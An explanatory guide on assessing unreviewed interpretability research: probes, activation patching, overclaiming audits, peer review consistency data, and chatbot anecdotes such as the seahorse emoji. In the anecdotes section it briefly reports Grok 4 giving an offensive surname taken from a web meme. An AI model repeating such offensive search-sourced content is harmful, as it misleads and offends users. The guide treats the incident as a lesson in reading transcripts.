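# How to assess unreviewed evidence about what happens inside neural networks

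## Where claims about network internals are published, and what review adds

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies the computations inside trained neural networks. It exists because developers design only the training process, and the network's mechanisms emerge from training. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey with 29 authors, that in almost all cases developers do not understand these mechanisms. Researchers in the field often post their results on a company's website, a forum or a preprint server. Journal or conference review may come months later or not at all, so readers often see a claim before any reviewer does.

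### The parts of a network

A language model is a network that predicts the next word of a text. Given the beginning *The fishermen pulled their boat onto the bank and stepped into the*, a good model puts a high probability on "mud" or "water" and a low one on "lobby". Something inside the model must distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money.

The model first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. Activations are the numbers a layer computes while the network processes an input. They change with the input, unlike the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training. The earliest activations at the word "bank" reflect little more than the word itself. Later ones can also carry information from "fishermen" and "boat", because components called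 attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones.

A neuron is a single unit in a layer and contributes one number to the activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that neurons are usually polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron responds to several kinds of thing, and that attention heads have the same problem. A researcher therefore usually can't label a neuron with one meaning, such as "riverside".

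Much current work therefore looks for features, which are directions in activation space that researchers claim each stand for one concept. The activations at "bank" are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each number. A direction assigns a weight to every axis, and the weighted sum of the activations gives the strength of the concept at that word. A "riverside" feature should score high on "bank" in the fishermen's sentence and low in *The robbers parked their van outside the bank and stepped into the*.

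A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers say carry out a task together. In the fishermen example, it might consist of one attention head that moves information from "boat" to "bank", a second that moves it to the last word, and some neurons there that raise the probability of "mud".

Researchers can study a model's activations without changing them. To find out whether the activations at "bank" separate the word's two senses, they collect many sentences containing the word, label each one "river" or "money", and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, the activations contain the distinction, but the model may not use it to pick the next word. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

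In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations and records what happens to the output. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form, activation patching. In the example, the researcher runs the robbers' sentence but replaces one component's activations with those it produced on the fishermen's sentence. If F is the model's preference for "mud" over "lobby", the component's score is F after the swap minus F before it. A large score is evidence that the component contributes to the choice. It does not establish a whole circuit, since a different comparison sentence or a different F can change which components score highest.

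Both methods need access to a model's activations. Outsiders can read and change the activations of an open-weight model because anyone can download its parameters. Only the developer holds the parameters of a closed model, so outsiders see little besides its output. A claim about the inside of a closed model therefore usually starts as a self-reported finding, meaning a result that was published by the people who obtained it and that nobody outside has checked.

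### The kinds of source

The places where such claims appear differ in who looks at the text beforehand and in whether it can change afterwards without anyone noticing.

| Source | Who checks it before it appears | Can it change without notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory web journal | Colleagues at the laboratory | Yes, the laboratory controls the page |
| System card (a developer's report on a model it releases) | The developer's staff | Yes, unless the developer logs its revisions |
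| Preprint on a server such as arXiv | Moderators, for topic and form and not for correctness | No, the server numbers each version and keeps the old ones |
| Forum post | Moderators at most, mainly for new users | Yes, the author can edit or delete it |
| Essay on a personal site or newsletter | Whomever the author asks | Yes |
| Social media post | Nobody | Authors can delete it; rules on edits vary by platform |
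| Conference or journal paper | Several reviewers and an editor or area chair | Seldom, since the venue keeps the published version |

The best-known laboratory web journal is the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, run by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It lists full-length articles alongside collections of small updates, and the two deserve different weight. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (September 2025) asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The team adds that it will probably never write up some of them. Citing an update as "Anthropic found" omits the team's caveat. For some full articles, the company also invites commentary from outside researchers. Most web pages don't get this scrutiny, but the commentators can't refuse publication as a referee can.

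Forum posts and social media threads rank low in the table, yet they contain much of the checking that takes place. Lan and colleagues point out that replications, failed follow-ups and small counter-results often appear only in blog posts, Twitter threads and Discord chat servers, because they are too minor for a paper. They add that this material gets buried and that its hosts or authors may delete it. Anyone who relies on such a page should save a dated copy, and anyone who relies on a preprint should note its version number.

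Researchers often publish claims about network internals without peer review, partly out of habit and partly for practical reasons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* took about eight months to get from preprint to journal, long enough for developers to replace the models a study describes. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, takes submissions as a single PDF with nine pages of main text, which rules out circuit diagrams that readers can click through. The journal Distill reviewed web articles with interactive figures, including an early series on circuits in image models, but its editors put it on hiatus in 2021, doubting that such work needed a journal. Anthropic's web journal began later that year.

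Reviewers cannot repeat work on a closed model's internals if the developer will not release the parameters. With an open-weight model, even a student can do real interpretability research on a small budget. Lan and colleagues compare the field's open online communities to open-source software development, where people post work first and others correct it.

### What reviewers do

In peer review, a few people who know the area read a paper and then argue about it with its authors. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for the main track, reviewers grade quality, clarity, significance and originality, put questions to the authors, and read their replies. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a set of papers, then recommends a decision. This process can catch many problems. As examples of problems that authors must answer, the handbook gives an incorrect proof that negates the main theorem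 and a missing critical baseline. Claims about network internals often lack such a baseline.

Under the same handbook, reviewers have to verify very little. They need not read the supplementary material, where authors put code and data. Running the code is optional, and the handbook mostly treats it as a security risk, advising reviewers to isolate it from their own machines. Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Only a 5 means that they checked the mathematics and other details carefully, and a 3, "fairly confident", means that they did not. A paper can pass on such reviews even if nobody outside the team has repeated any of its experiments. Some groups have begun to automate reruns, but no step of the NeurIPS procedure requires one.

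Reviewers also disagree with one another, and NeurIPS has measured how much. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe an experiment they ran as program chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the same range of expertise. Four papers dropped out before the experiment ended.

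The chairs of the 2021 conference ran a larger version, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*. They made a copy of each of 882 papers, assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split these people at random into two committees, one for each copy. Neither committee knew about the other.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
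|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| The same share if committees accepted at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee rejected | 43 of 87 (49.4%) | 203 of 401 (50.6%) |
| Rejections that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

(Cortes and Lawrence print 25.0% for the 43 split decisions. Dividing 43 by 166 gives 25.9%, the figure that Beygelzimer and colleagues use.)

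The row on chance is calculated from the acceptance rate. If each committee accepts a share p of papers at random, they disagree on 2p(1−p) of them, which is 35.1% at the 2021 rate of 22.7%. Real committees disagreed about a third less often. Acceptance is still only moderate evidence. A paper picked at random had a 23% chance of acceptance by a given 2021 committee, which rose to 49% if the other committee had accepted it and fell to 15% if the other had rejected it.

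Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to the reviewers' scores. They modelled the score that reviewer j gave to paper i as

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

where f is the quality that all reviewers of the paper see alike, b is the reviewer's general leniency or severity, and ε is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The fitted variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. After correction for leniency, about half of the variation in scores reflected something that the other reviewers did not share. The scores also failed to predict influence among the 414 accepted papers: seven years on, their correlation with citations was 0.05, with a standard error about as large. Among rejected papers that later came out elsewhere, there was a correlation. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying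 good ones.

They also stress that committees can agree without being right. Two committees that both counted references would agree perfectly and judge badly. The 2021 survey of area chairs bears more directly on correctness. At least one chair sent feedback on 99 of the 203 split papers, and in 48% of the answers the chair called the paper borderline and reported no real disagreement. Some chairs had differed over how much a contribution was worth. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw. A reader therefore can't tell from a paper's acceptance whether another committee would have found a serious problem in it.

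In 50 of the 2021 pairs, the authors replied only to the reviews of the copy with the higher scores, which may have made the two decisions more likely to differ.

### Review in 2025 and 2026

Conferences have grown a great deal since those experiments. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. The chairs of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, report 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people. ICLR also had problems that the consistency experiments did not test for. Someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing site to publish the identities of authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and collusion followed. The chairs reset all scores to what they were before authors replied and gave every paper a new area chair. They also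 rejected papers that listed nonexistent works as references.

Some reviewers had large language models write their reviews. ICLR ran two detectors over all reviews and warned area chairs about those that both flagged as wholly machine-written, but the retrospective gives no count. Pangram, a company that sells such a detector, used it to estimate that 21% of the reviews, or 15,899, were fully generated. The company says its detector classified no human review from 2022 as fully generated.

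None of this proves that the typical review has become worse. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026), Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues scored reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system of the main language-technology conferences. They measured how much a review contains, whether authors could act on it, and whether its judgements are tied to specific parts of the paper. They found no consistent decline in the median. But the share of bad reviews can grow without lowering the median, and a review can score well on these measures and still miss a serious flaw.

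*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, estimates how consistently ICLR committees would judge the same papers. Huang fitted a statistical model to 134,912 public ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 and used it to simulate pairs of committees. The paired committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. Huang also tested the method against the 2021 experiment. It predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per committee, but the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, excluding withdrawn ones. The method therefore overstated reviewers' consistency, and the true ICLR figure may well be higher than the estimate. Testing a method against outside data and plainly reporting that the test went partly wrong is about what one would want from an unreviewed source.

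Organisers have meanwhile started to use language models openly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference that generated reviews for 22,977 papers in under a day. It reports that authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred these reviews to human ones on technical accuracy, though their preference is weak evidence of accuracy. A randomised experiment at NeurIPS in 2026, which compares reviewers who work unaided with reviewers who can consult a model, should be more informative.

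### When a paper's status changes

"Unreviewed" describes a document's status on a given date. Sharkey and colleagues posted their survey as a preprint on 27 January 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a reviewed version that September. The later version adds some material, such as an overview table of methods, but both warn that probes detect only correlations, and that warning was already sound before review. Conferences have since accepted several of the preprints that the following sections examine. Before calling a paper unreviewed, it is worth searching for its title on OpenReview, the site where many of these venues run their reviewing. NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers there, and the objections in them can be more useful to a reader than the fact that the paper was accepted.

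Peer review does not settle disputes about mechanisms either. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that each explanation was partly correct, and that the two studies could not be compared because their methods differed.

The absence of review is therefore a reason for readers to check a claim themselves, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. They lack the reviewers' objections and a moderately strong signal of the claim's reliability. The checks most relevant to network internals, such as whether the method also "finds" something in a random model or whether anyone intervened on the supposed mechanism, are the same for a forum post as for a conference paper. How far a reader can take them depends more on access than on venue. A blog post about an open-weight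 model, with its code attached, allows more of them than a reviewed paper about a closed model.

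## Working out what a report claims and what evidence it needs

"The model understands deception" could mean that a probe can distinguish deceptive texts from honest ones, or that a particular set of neurons makes the model deceive people. These claims need very different experiments, so a reader has to work out which one the authors mean before looking at the evidence.

Readers can work out what a report claims and what evidence it needs by rewriting its headline as a sentence with four parts: the model, the internal object (such as a neuron, a direction or one layer's activations), the claimed relation between that object and something else, and the scope (the models, inputs and settings tested).

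### Rewriting a headline

Take an invented case. A team runs an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 4,000 short English statements about cities and chemical elements, half of them true. It trains a probe on the activations for 3,000 statements, and the probe then labels the other 1,000 as true or false with 91% accuracy. The claim grows as people retell it:

| Where it appears | Wording | What changed |
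|---|---|---|
| Results table | Probe on layer 15: 91% accuracy on 1,000 new statements | |
| Abstract | "Language models represent whether a statement is true" | One model became "language models", "predicts" became "represent", and the topics disappeared |
| Blog post | "Language models know what is true" | "Represent" became "know" |
| Headline | "AI knows when it is lying" | The team's test statements became the model's own assertions, and falsehood became lying |

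Each writer in this chain shortens the previous version and picks a livelier verb, and none of them needs to be dishonest. The version to judge is the one the experiment tested: *in this 8-billion-parameter model, a linear probe on the layer-15 activations predicts whether a statement is true, for short English statements about cities and chemical elements*. An assessor may well find that the evidence supports this claim but not the headline.

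A reader can recover that version from a real paper by finding the table or figure behind each sentence of the abstract. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes software that retrieves the relevant evidence for each claim from the body of a paper and scores how far the claim overstates it. Its developers had eight language models annotate more than 10,000 sets of claims and evidence from ICLR and NeurIPS papers, and calibrated the scores with comments from peer reviewers.

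The internal object is often the hardest part to fill in, because its name may already contain the conclusion. "The truth direction" is the team's label for a list of weights. If the true statements in the test were also the more familiar ones, "the familiarity direction" would fit the data equally well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that any label holds only relative to the examples the researchers contrasted, and that different examples might suggest another label. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, adds that reproducing how researchers chose their labels will matter more than rerunning their code. A reader should write "the direction that this probe found" until somebody has tested the alternatives.

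The rewritten sentence should also make clear what result would count against it. Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to revise a claim in steps to do this. They start with the claim that feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of input, are the foundation of how networks function. Nobody can test this, because nobody knows what it would mean for it to be false. The second version predicts only that such neurons exist, without a baseline for how many would occur by chance. The third predicts that ablating them will lower the network's accuracy.

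In the final version, ablating neurons that are selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and the loss should grow with the neurons' selectivity. Morcos and Leavitt add the rival hypothesis that the network relies more on directions that run across many neurons. If so, ablating those directions should do more damage than ablating the curve-selective neurons. Running both experiments is informative whatever the results.

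### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The relation a claim asserts determines what evidence it needs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which Joshi and colleagues apply to interpretability. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher level.

| Level | Question | Typical methods | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
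| Association | Do these activations vary with the property? | Probes, recording which inputs activate a feature, looking at attention patterns | "predicts", "is decodable from", "activates on" |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change the output? | Activation patching, ablation, steering | "affects", "drives", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | On this particular input, would the output have differed if the activations had? | Tests on a single run, with a model of what stays fixed | "would not have answered yes without" |

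"Encodes" is ambiguous, and Joshi and colleagues use it inconsistently. The codebook for their audit of published papers lists it with the strongest claims, beside "computes" and "the circuit", but their checklist for authors requires only evidence of association for "X encodes Y". A workable rule is to read "encodes" as a claim that the information is recoverable from the activations, for which a probe is the right evidence. Authors who also conclude that the model uses the information, or that changing it would change the model's behaviour, need evidence from an intervention.

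"Drives" is simpler, since it always needs an intervention. "The mechanism is" needs more evidence, because "the" implies that there is only one. If researchers patch a set of components and the output changes as expected, they have found one set that can produce the change. Other sets might also produce it, and a different search might have found one of them. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from choosing the right level, because an experiment can be of the right kind and still leave several mechanisms that fit the results. Researchers have to rule out the alternatives before they can write "the mechanism".

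### One claim at every level

"The model represents whether a statement is true" can be a claim at any of the three levels, and the invented team would need different experiments for each.

At the level of association, let t stand for whether the statement is true and h for the layer-15 activations. The claim is then

$$p(t \mid h) \neq p(t)$$

Someone who sees the activations can predict the truth of the statement better than someone who doesn't. The 91% accuracy is evidence for this if the team shows that the probe has not merely learned the labels itself. The team should also try to separate truth from familiarity, for example by adding obscure true statements and popular misconceptions. It could also test the probe on a topic absent from its training set. If accuracy stays high, the team can write that truth is decodable from layer 15, but not yet that the model uses this information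 when it answers questions.

For an intervention, the team takes the probe's direction v, adds it to the activations at some strength α, and asks the model whether each statement is true. The quantity of interest is the probability of the answer y:

$$p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := h + \alpha v))$$

The term "do" means that the experimenter sets the activations rather than just recording them. If "yes" becomes more likely as α increases, and a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the team can say that adding v makes the model answer "yes" more often under the tested conditions. But v might only push the model towards the word "yes". To check, the team can ask the model whether each statement is *false*. A truth direction should now produce fewer yeses, while a "yes" direction should still produce more. Joshi and colleagues call a direction that passes only the first test a "control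 handle", meaning that it changes the behaviour but may not be a variable the model computes with.

A counterfactual claim is about a single run. For example, it might say that a model that answered "yes" to *Canberra is the capital of Australia* would have answered "no" if layer 15 had not marked the statement as true, with everything else the same. Pearl's procedure for evaluating counterfactuals has three steps: infer from the actual run what else shaped it, change the one variable, and recompute the outcome with the rest held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard patching performs only the second step and lacks the causal model that the others need. They list as an open question when patching gives the same answer as a proper counterfactual in language models.

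That verdict seems a little harsh for open-weight models. A researcher who has the parameters can rerun the same statement with different numbers at layer 15, fix any randomness, and see what the network outputs. This establishes what those numbers do on that input, but not whether they represent truth and nothing else. If v also carries familiarity, the team has changed both and can't tell which one the answer depended on.

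Finally, suppose the team wants to call this direction *the* mechanism by which the model judges truth. It should remove the direction and check whether the model still answers correctly by some other route. It should also repeat the search with other statements and starting points, to see whether another direction or set of components explains the answers as well. Even then, the claim covers only the kinds of statement tested. Joshi and colleagues cite probes that fail on new kinds of data, and edits to a model's stored facts that fail when someone rephrases the question.

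### How often wording exceeds evidence

Joshi and colleagues also audited published work to see how often authors use wording from a higher level than their method. They took 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026, from the main machine-learning and language-technology venues, their workshops, and preprints. They chose papers to cover the main types of method rather than sampling at random.

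A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did most of the rating. It read each paper, copied out its claims, and assigned one level to the method and one to the wording. A claim counted as an overclaim if its wording was at a higher level than its method. The researchers wrote the definitions, reviewed worked examples, and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers; 84% of those claims needed no correction. By this primary rating, 53.5% of claims were overclaims, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere in the papers, so reading the authors' discussion instead of the abstract doesn't avoid the problem, though the results tables are safer.

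Seven language models then rated the same claims from a fixed prompt:

| Rater | Overclaims |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5's rate in this table is almost 12 percentage points below its primary rating, for which it worked interactively, with search tools and human oversight.

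Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They had set a target beforehand of more than 0.6. The seven raters, all of them models, reached 0.66 on the level of the method but only 0.56 on the level of the wording. All seven agreed on the level of the wording for about a third of the claims. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that even agreement is weak evidence here, because the models learned from much of the same interpretability literature and may share its habits.

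The audit's results also depend heavily on its coding rules. The primary rating placed the methods behind 150 claims at the intervention level and those behind 36 at association, with none at counterfactual. The raters coded "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, so any claim that used them counted as an overclaim. The paper's checklist requires only association for "encodes", and under that rule many of the 23 claims rated two levels above their method might no longer count as overclaims. The raters also coded "may encode" the same as "encodes", so hedging a claim did not lower its level.

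The share of claims worded above the level of their method fell to 47.0% when Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims that rested only on conventional phrasing. They conclude that the share is between 47 and 54%, but the spread between raters suggests a much wider range, from about a third to two thirds. Even a third is high enough to justify checking the verb in every claim.

The audit measured wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the papers' findings are wrong. One of their worked examples is a paper that described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, based on ablations and an analysis of the model's parameters. Several groups have since replicated its results. ICML lists *Position* among its 2026 posters, but the details of the audit are in an appendix, and the listing doesn't show whether any reviewer checked them. The model calls cost Joshi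 and colleagues about $139. They have posted their code and ratings, though not the names of the papers, so others could repeat the rating with human raters.

### Assumptions behind a causal claim

A causal question can remain open even after a successful intervention. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measurement would answer the causal question. They point out that economists already expect this of one another.

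In the patching experiment on the word "bank", suppose the swapped activations make the model rank "mud" above "lobby". To conclude that the component normally carries the river meaning, the researcher must assume that the swap did not activate a route that is otherwise inactive, and that ranking "mud" above "lobby" is a good measure of the river meaning. A claim about a whole circuit also requires assuming that the circuit includes every route that matters. The size of the patching effect can't confirm any of these assumptions. Lin and Liu summarize this as "Validation is not identification", and they use the term "validation-metric substitution" for presenting a good score as causal support without stating the assumptions.

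Summaries of their paper describe an audit of either 10 or 30 papers. The May 2026 version contains both audits. In the smaller one, a single coder assessed the main text of 10 papers chosen to cover several families of method. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five substituted a validation metric for such assumptions, and three partly did so. Only two kept metrics and assumptions separate, and the main purpose of both was to expose flaws in existing methods.

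For the larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. They found no dedicated section in any paper, and they found substitution in 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The two coders agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (again, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When another coder coded the same 30 papers, the kappa with the earlier labels was 0.08.

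Lin and Liu treat the count of 0 out of 30 as their most robust result, but it is weak evidence because a section on assumptions would be in the main text, which these coders did not read. Only the 10-paper audit provides evidence on whether such sections exist, and it relies on one person's judgement.

Counting sections can also miss assumptions disclosed elsewhere in a paper. In 2023, Wang and colleagues described a circuit in the small language model GPT-2. Lin and Liu fault them for not stating that their circuit covered all causal routes, but Joshi and colleagues cite the same work for the point that several circuits can produce the same behaviour. A reader should therefore look for assumptions in the results and limitations too.

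The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to state in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in the main text. For each core assumption, they want a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it. Authors should also discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu answer the objection that such formality is premature by arguing that anyone who interprets an intervention already makes these assumptions, so authors need only write them down. They concede that the disclosure sections could become boilerplate, so they want reviewers to check them for real tests.

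### Exploratory work

Much of what researchers post on forums and laboratory websites is exploratory. They look through a model for patterns and possible explanations without first fixing a prediction. In confirmatory work, they state the prediction and the test before collecting new data. Some researchers object that requiring this would stifle exploration, since early work has to be loose and most of its ideas will turn out wrong anyway.

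The objection is a good defence of loose methods. Morcos and Leavitt criticise untested intuitions severely, but they still want researchers to start from intuition, and they note that a visualisation can suggest a hypothesis that someone else tests by other means. However, the objection does not excuse describing exploratory results as if they confirmed a hypothesis. A network has so many neurons, layers and directions that a long enough search will find something striking by chance. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity, because they had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

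The invented truth probe could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the team trained a probe on each of 32 layers, tested all of them on the same 1,000 statements, and reported layer 15 because it scored best. Its 91% score would then be partly luck. The result would still be worth posting as exploratory, in roughly these words: *we tried 32 layers of one model, layer 15 did best on statements about cities and elements, and we have not tested it on anything else*. To confirm it, the team would settle on the layer, the probe and a passing score, then test the probe once on new statements.

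Others defend a pragmatic approach, in which researchers judge a method by whether it works on a useful task and worry less about what a direction represents. Someone who only wants to filter out false statements may not care whether the probe detects truth or familiarity. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on the test task is informative about other data only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail elsewhere. A filter that detects familiarity would work on the team's statements but miss popular misconceptions, the false statements its users would most want to catch.

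In a note to their checklist, Joshi and colleagues say they do not want to discourage exploratory work or make it harder to publish. They think a paper that names its level of evidence and limits its scope, even if its claims are narrower, contributes more than one worded more strongly than its evidence allows. They ask for less than Lin and Liu do. A forum author who has spent a weekend on an open-weight model can't test every assumption behind a causal claim, but can write "predicts" instead of "represents" and name the model.

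## Judging anecdotes and what models say about themselves

In September 2025, people began asking chatbots whether there is a seahorse emoji. There has never been one, but ChatGPT often answered yes, printed a fish or a horse instead, corrected itself and tried again, sometimes at great length. *Seahorse Benchmark*, an informal test site that grew out of the joke, traces it to a screenshot posted on X on 6 September.

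A screenshot like this is a behavioural anecdote, meaning one or a few outputs shown as evidence without a count of the attempts. It proves that the model can produce the output, which refutes any claim that it never does. It can also suggest a hypothesis about the model's internals, such as that something in the network represents the seahorse emoji as real. But it can't test that hypothesis, because many internal processes could produce the same words. The model might say yes to any question about a plausible animal emoji, or it might be repeating people who misremember a seahorse emoji.

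### Other explanations for a transcript

A screenshot may not show all the text that produced an answer. Developers usually place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message, and many products also feed search results to the model. When users asked Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, for its surname, it sometimes gave an offensive answer. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". If xAI is right, the name came from a web page, but someone with only the transcript might have concluded that the network contained a sinister self-image.

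A model may also be imitating its training text. Forums and fiction contain people who correct themselves, panic, or talk as if trapped inside a machine, and a model trained on such text can produce more of it without being in any corresponding state. This could account for part of the seahorse transcripts, because a flustered correction is a likely continuation once the model has written "yes, here it is" followed by a fish.

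Tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens, explains another group of odd outputs. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" receives the word as one or a few tokens, not as ten letters, so the mistake is weak evidence about its ability to count.

Finally, developers change their models, sometimes without changing the product's name, and small changes in wording matter too. The software vendor Opper runs a site where several models vote on a question. On Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji*, OpenAI's GPT-5 voted yes and gave the code point U+1F99F, which is the mosquito emoji. The older o3 voted no. On Opper's *Is there a sea horse emoji*, which also asked the models to print the emoji, GPT-5 voted no. On a third Opper page, the newer GPT-5.4 voted no and xAI's Grok 4.20 voted yes. These are single runs, so they can't show whether the wording, an update or chance made the difference.

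Publicity makes later tests even harder. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly, and that both also had information about a blog post on the phenomenon. A correct answer may therefore come from an article about the question. To test the same weakness in a newer model, it is better to ask about another animal that has no emoji and hasn't been in the news.

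### How many attempts were there?

Selection can make a rare output look typical. If a model gives an output with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an output has a 1% chance of appearing on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so one person can probably find it in an afternoon. If 10,000 people each try a prompt once, there is also about a 63% chance that at least one of them sees an output with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, and those who don't see it have little reason to post their results.

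A few failed attempts to reproduce an output are also weak evidence that the report is wrong. If a sceptic tries the prompt 20 times and never gets the reported output, the highest rate still compatible with this, at 95% confidence, is the p for which (1 − p)^20 = 0.05, or about 14%. The output could occur in one conversation out of eight and the sceptic could still have missed it.

| Attempts | Chance of seeing a 1% output at least once | Highest rate still compatible with never seeing the output |
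|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 20 | 18% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

Both columns assume independent attempts. Most models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, the model almost always chooses the highest-scoring token, so twenty runs of the same prompt produce nearly identical answers. In that case, it is better to vary the prompt's wording.

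A count is still hard to interpret without a control prompt, which is the same request with the interesting part changed. For years, Willison has asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as a joke benchmark, and people began to suspect that developers were training their models to do it well. Willison (2026) describes a test of this by Dylan Castillo, who combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts and ran each one three times on seven models, for a total of 1,008 drawings. Two other models helped grade them. The pelicans on bicycles were no better than the rest. Someone who saw only those pelicans could have mistaken a good drawing for evidence of special training.

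Someone who wants to use an anecdote as evidence should therefore ask its author for:

- the exact prompt, including earlier messages, any system prompt, and whether the model could search the web
- the full version name of the model, and the date
- the sampling settings, above all the temperature
- the number of attempts, and how many of them gave the reported output
- the result of at least one control prompt

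If the author kept no count, the transcript still proves that the output is possible. Repeating the prompt 50 times usually costs very little, so a missing count is easy to obtain while the model is still available.

### Following the seahorse into the layers

Theia Vogel, then an independent researcher, wrote *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* in the autumn of 2025. The post uses a method called the logit lens to look inside one of Meta's open-weight Llama models.

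The method reuses the last step of the network. After the final layer, a language model normalises the activations and multiplies them by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of what happens when users tell a model not to say a particular word, writes the probability of token X at layer ℓ as

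$$P^{(\ell)}(X)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)_X$$

Here h is the list of activations after layer ℓ and W_U is the unembedding matrix. At the last layer, the formula must return the model's real output probabilities, and the study checks this for every prompt. Anyone who uses the lens can easily run the same test. The lens comes from an unreviewed 2020 forum post, *interpreting GPT*, which described it as a simple and partial view of the model.

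Vogel ran the Llama model up to the point where the emoji should appear and read off the tokens each layer favoured. Vogel interprets the intermediate layers as holding something like "sea horse" combined with "emoji". This kind of combination works well for emoji that exist, such as the horse, but no token matches a seahorse emoji, so the final step outputs the nearest one.

An invented example with three numbers shows how this could happen. Let the activations be (1, 1, 2), for "sea", "horse" and "emoji". The final step multiplies them with each token's row and adds up the products:

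| Token | Row | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The word "horse" | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |

The right token would score highest if it were in the vocabulary. Without it, the horse and fish tokens tie for the highest score, and small differences elsewhere determine which one the model outputs. The model then reads that output, which doesn't fit the sentence before it, and starts correcting itself.

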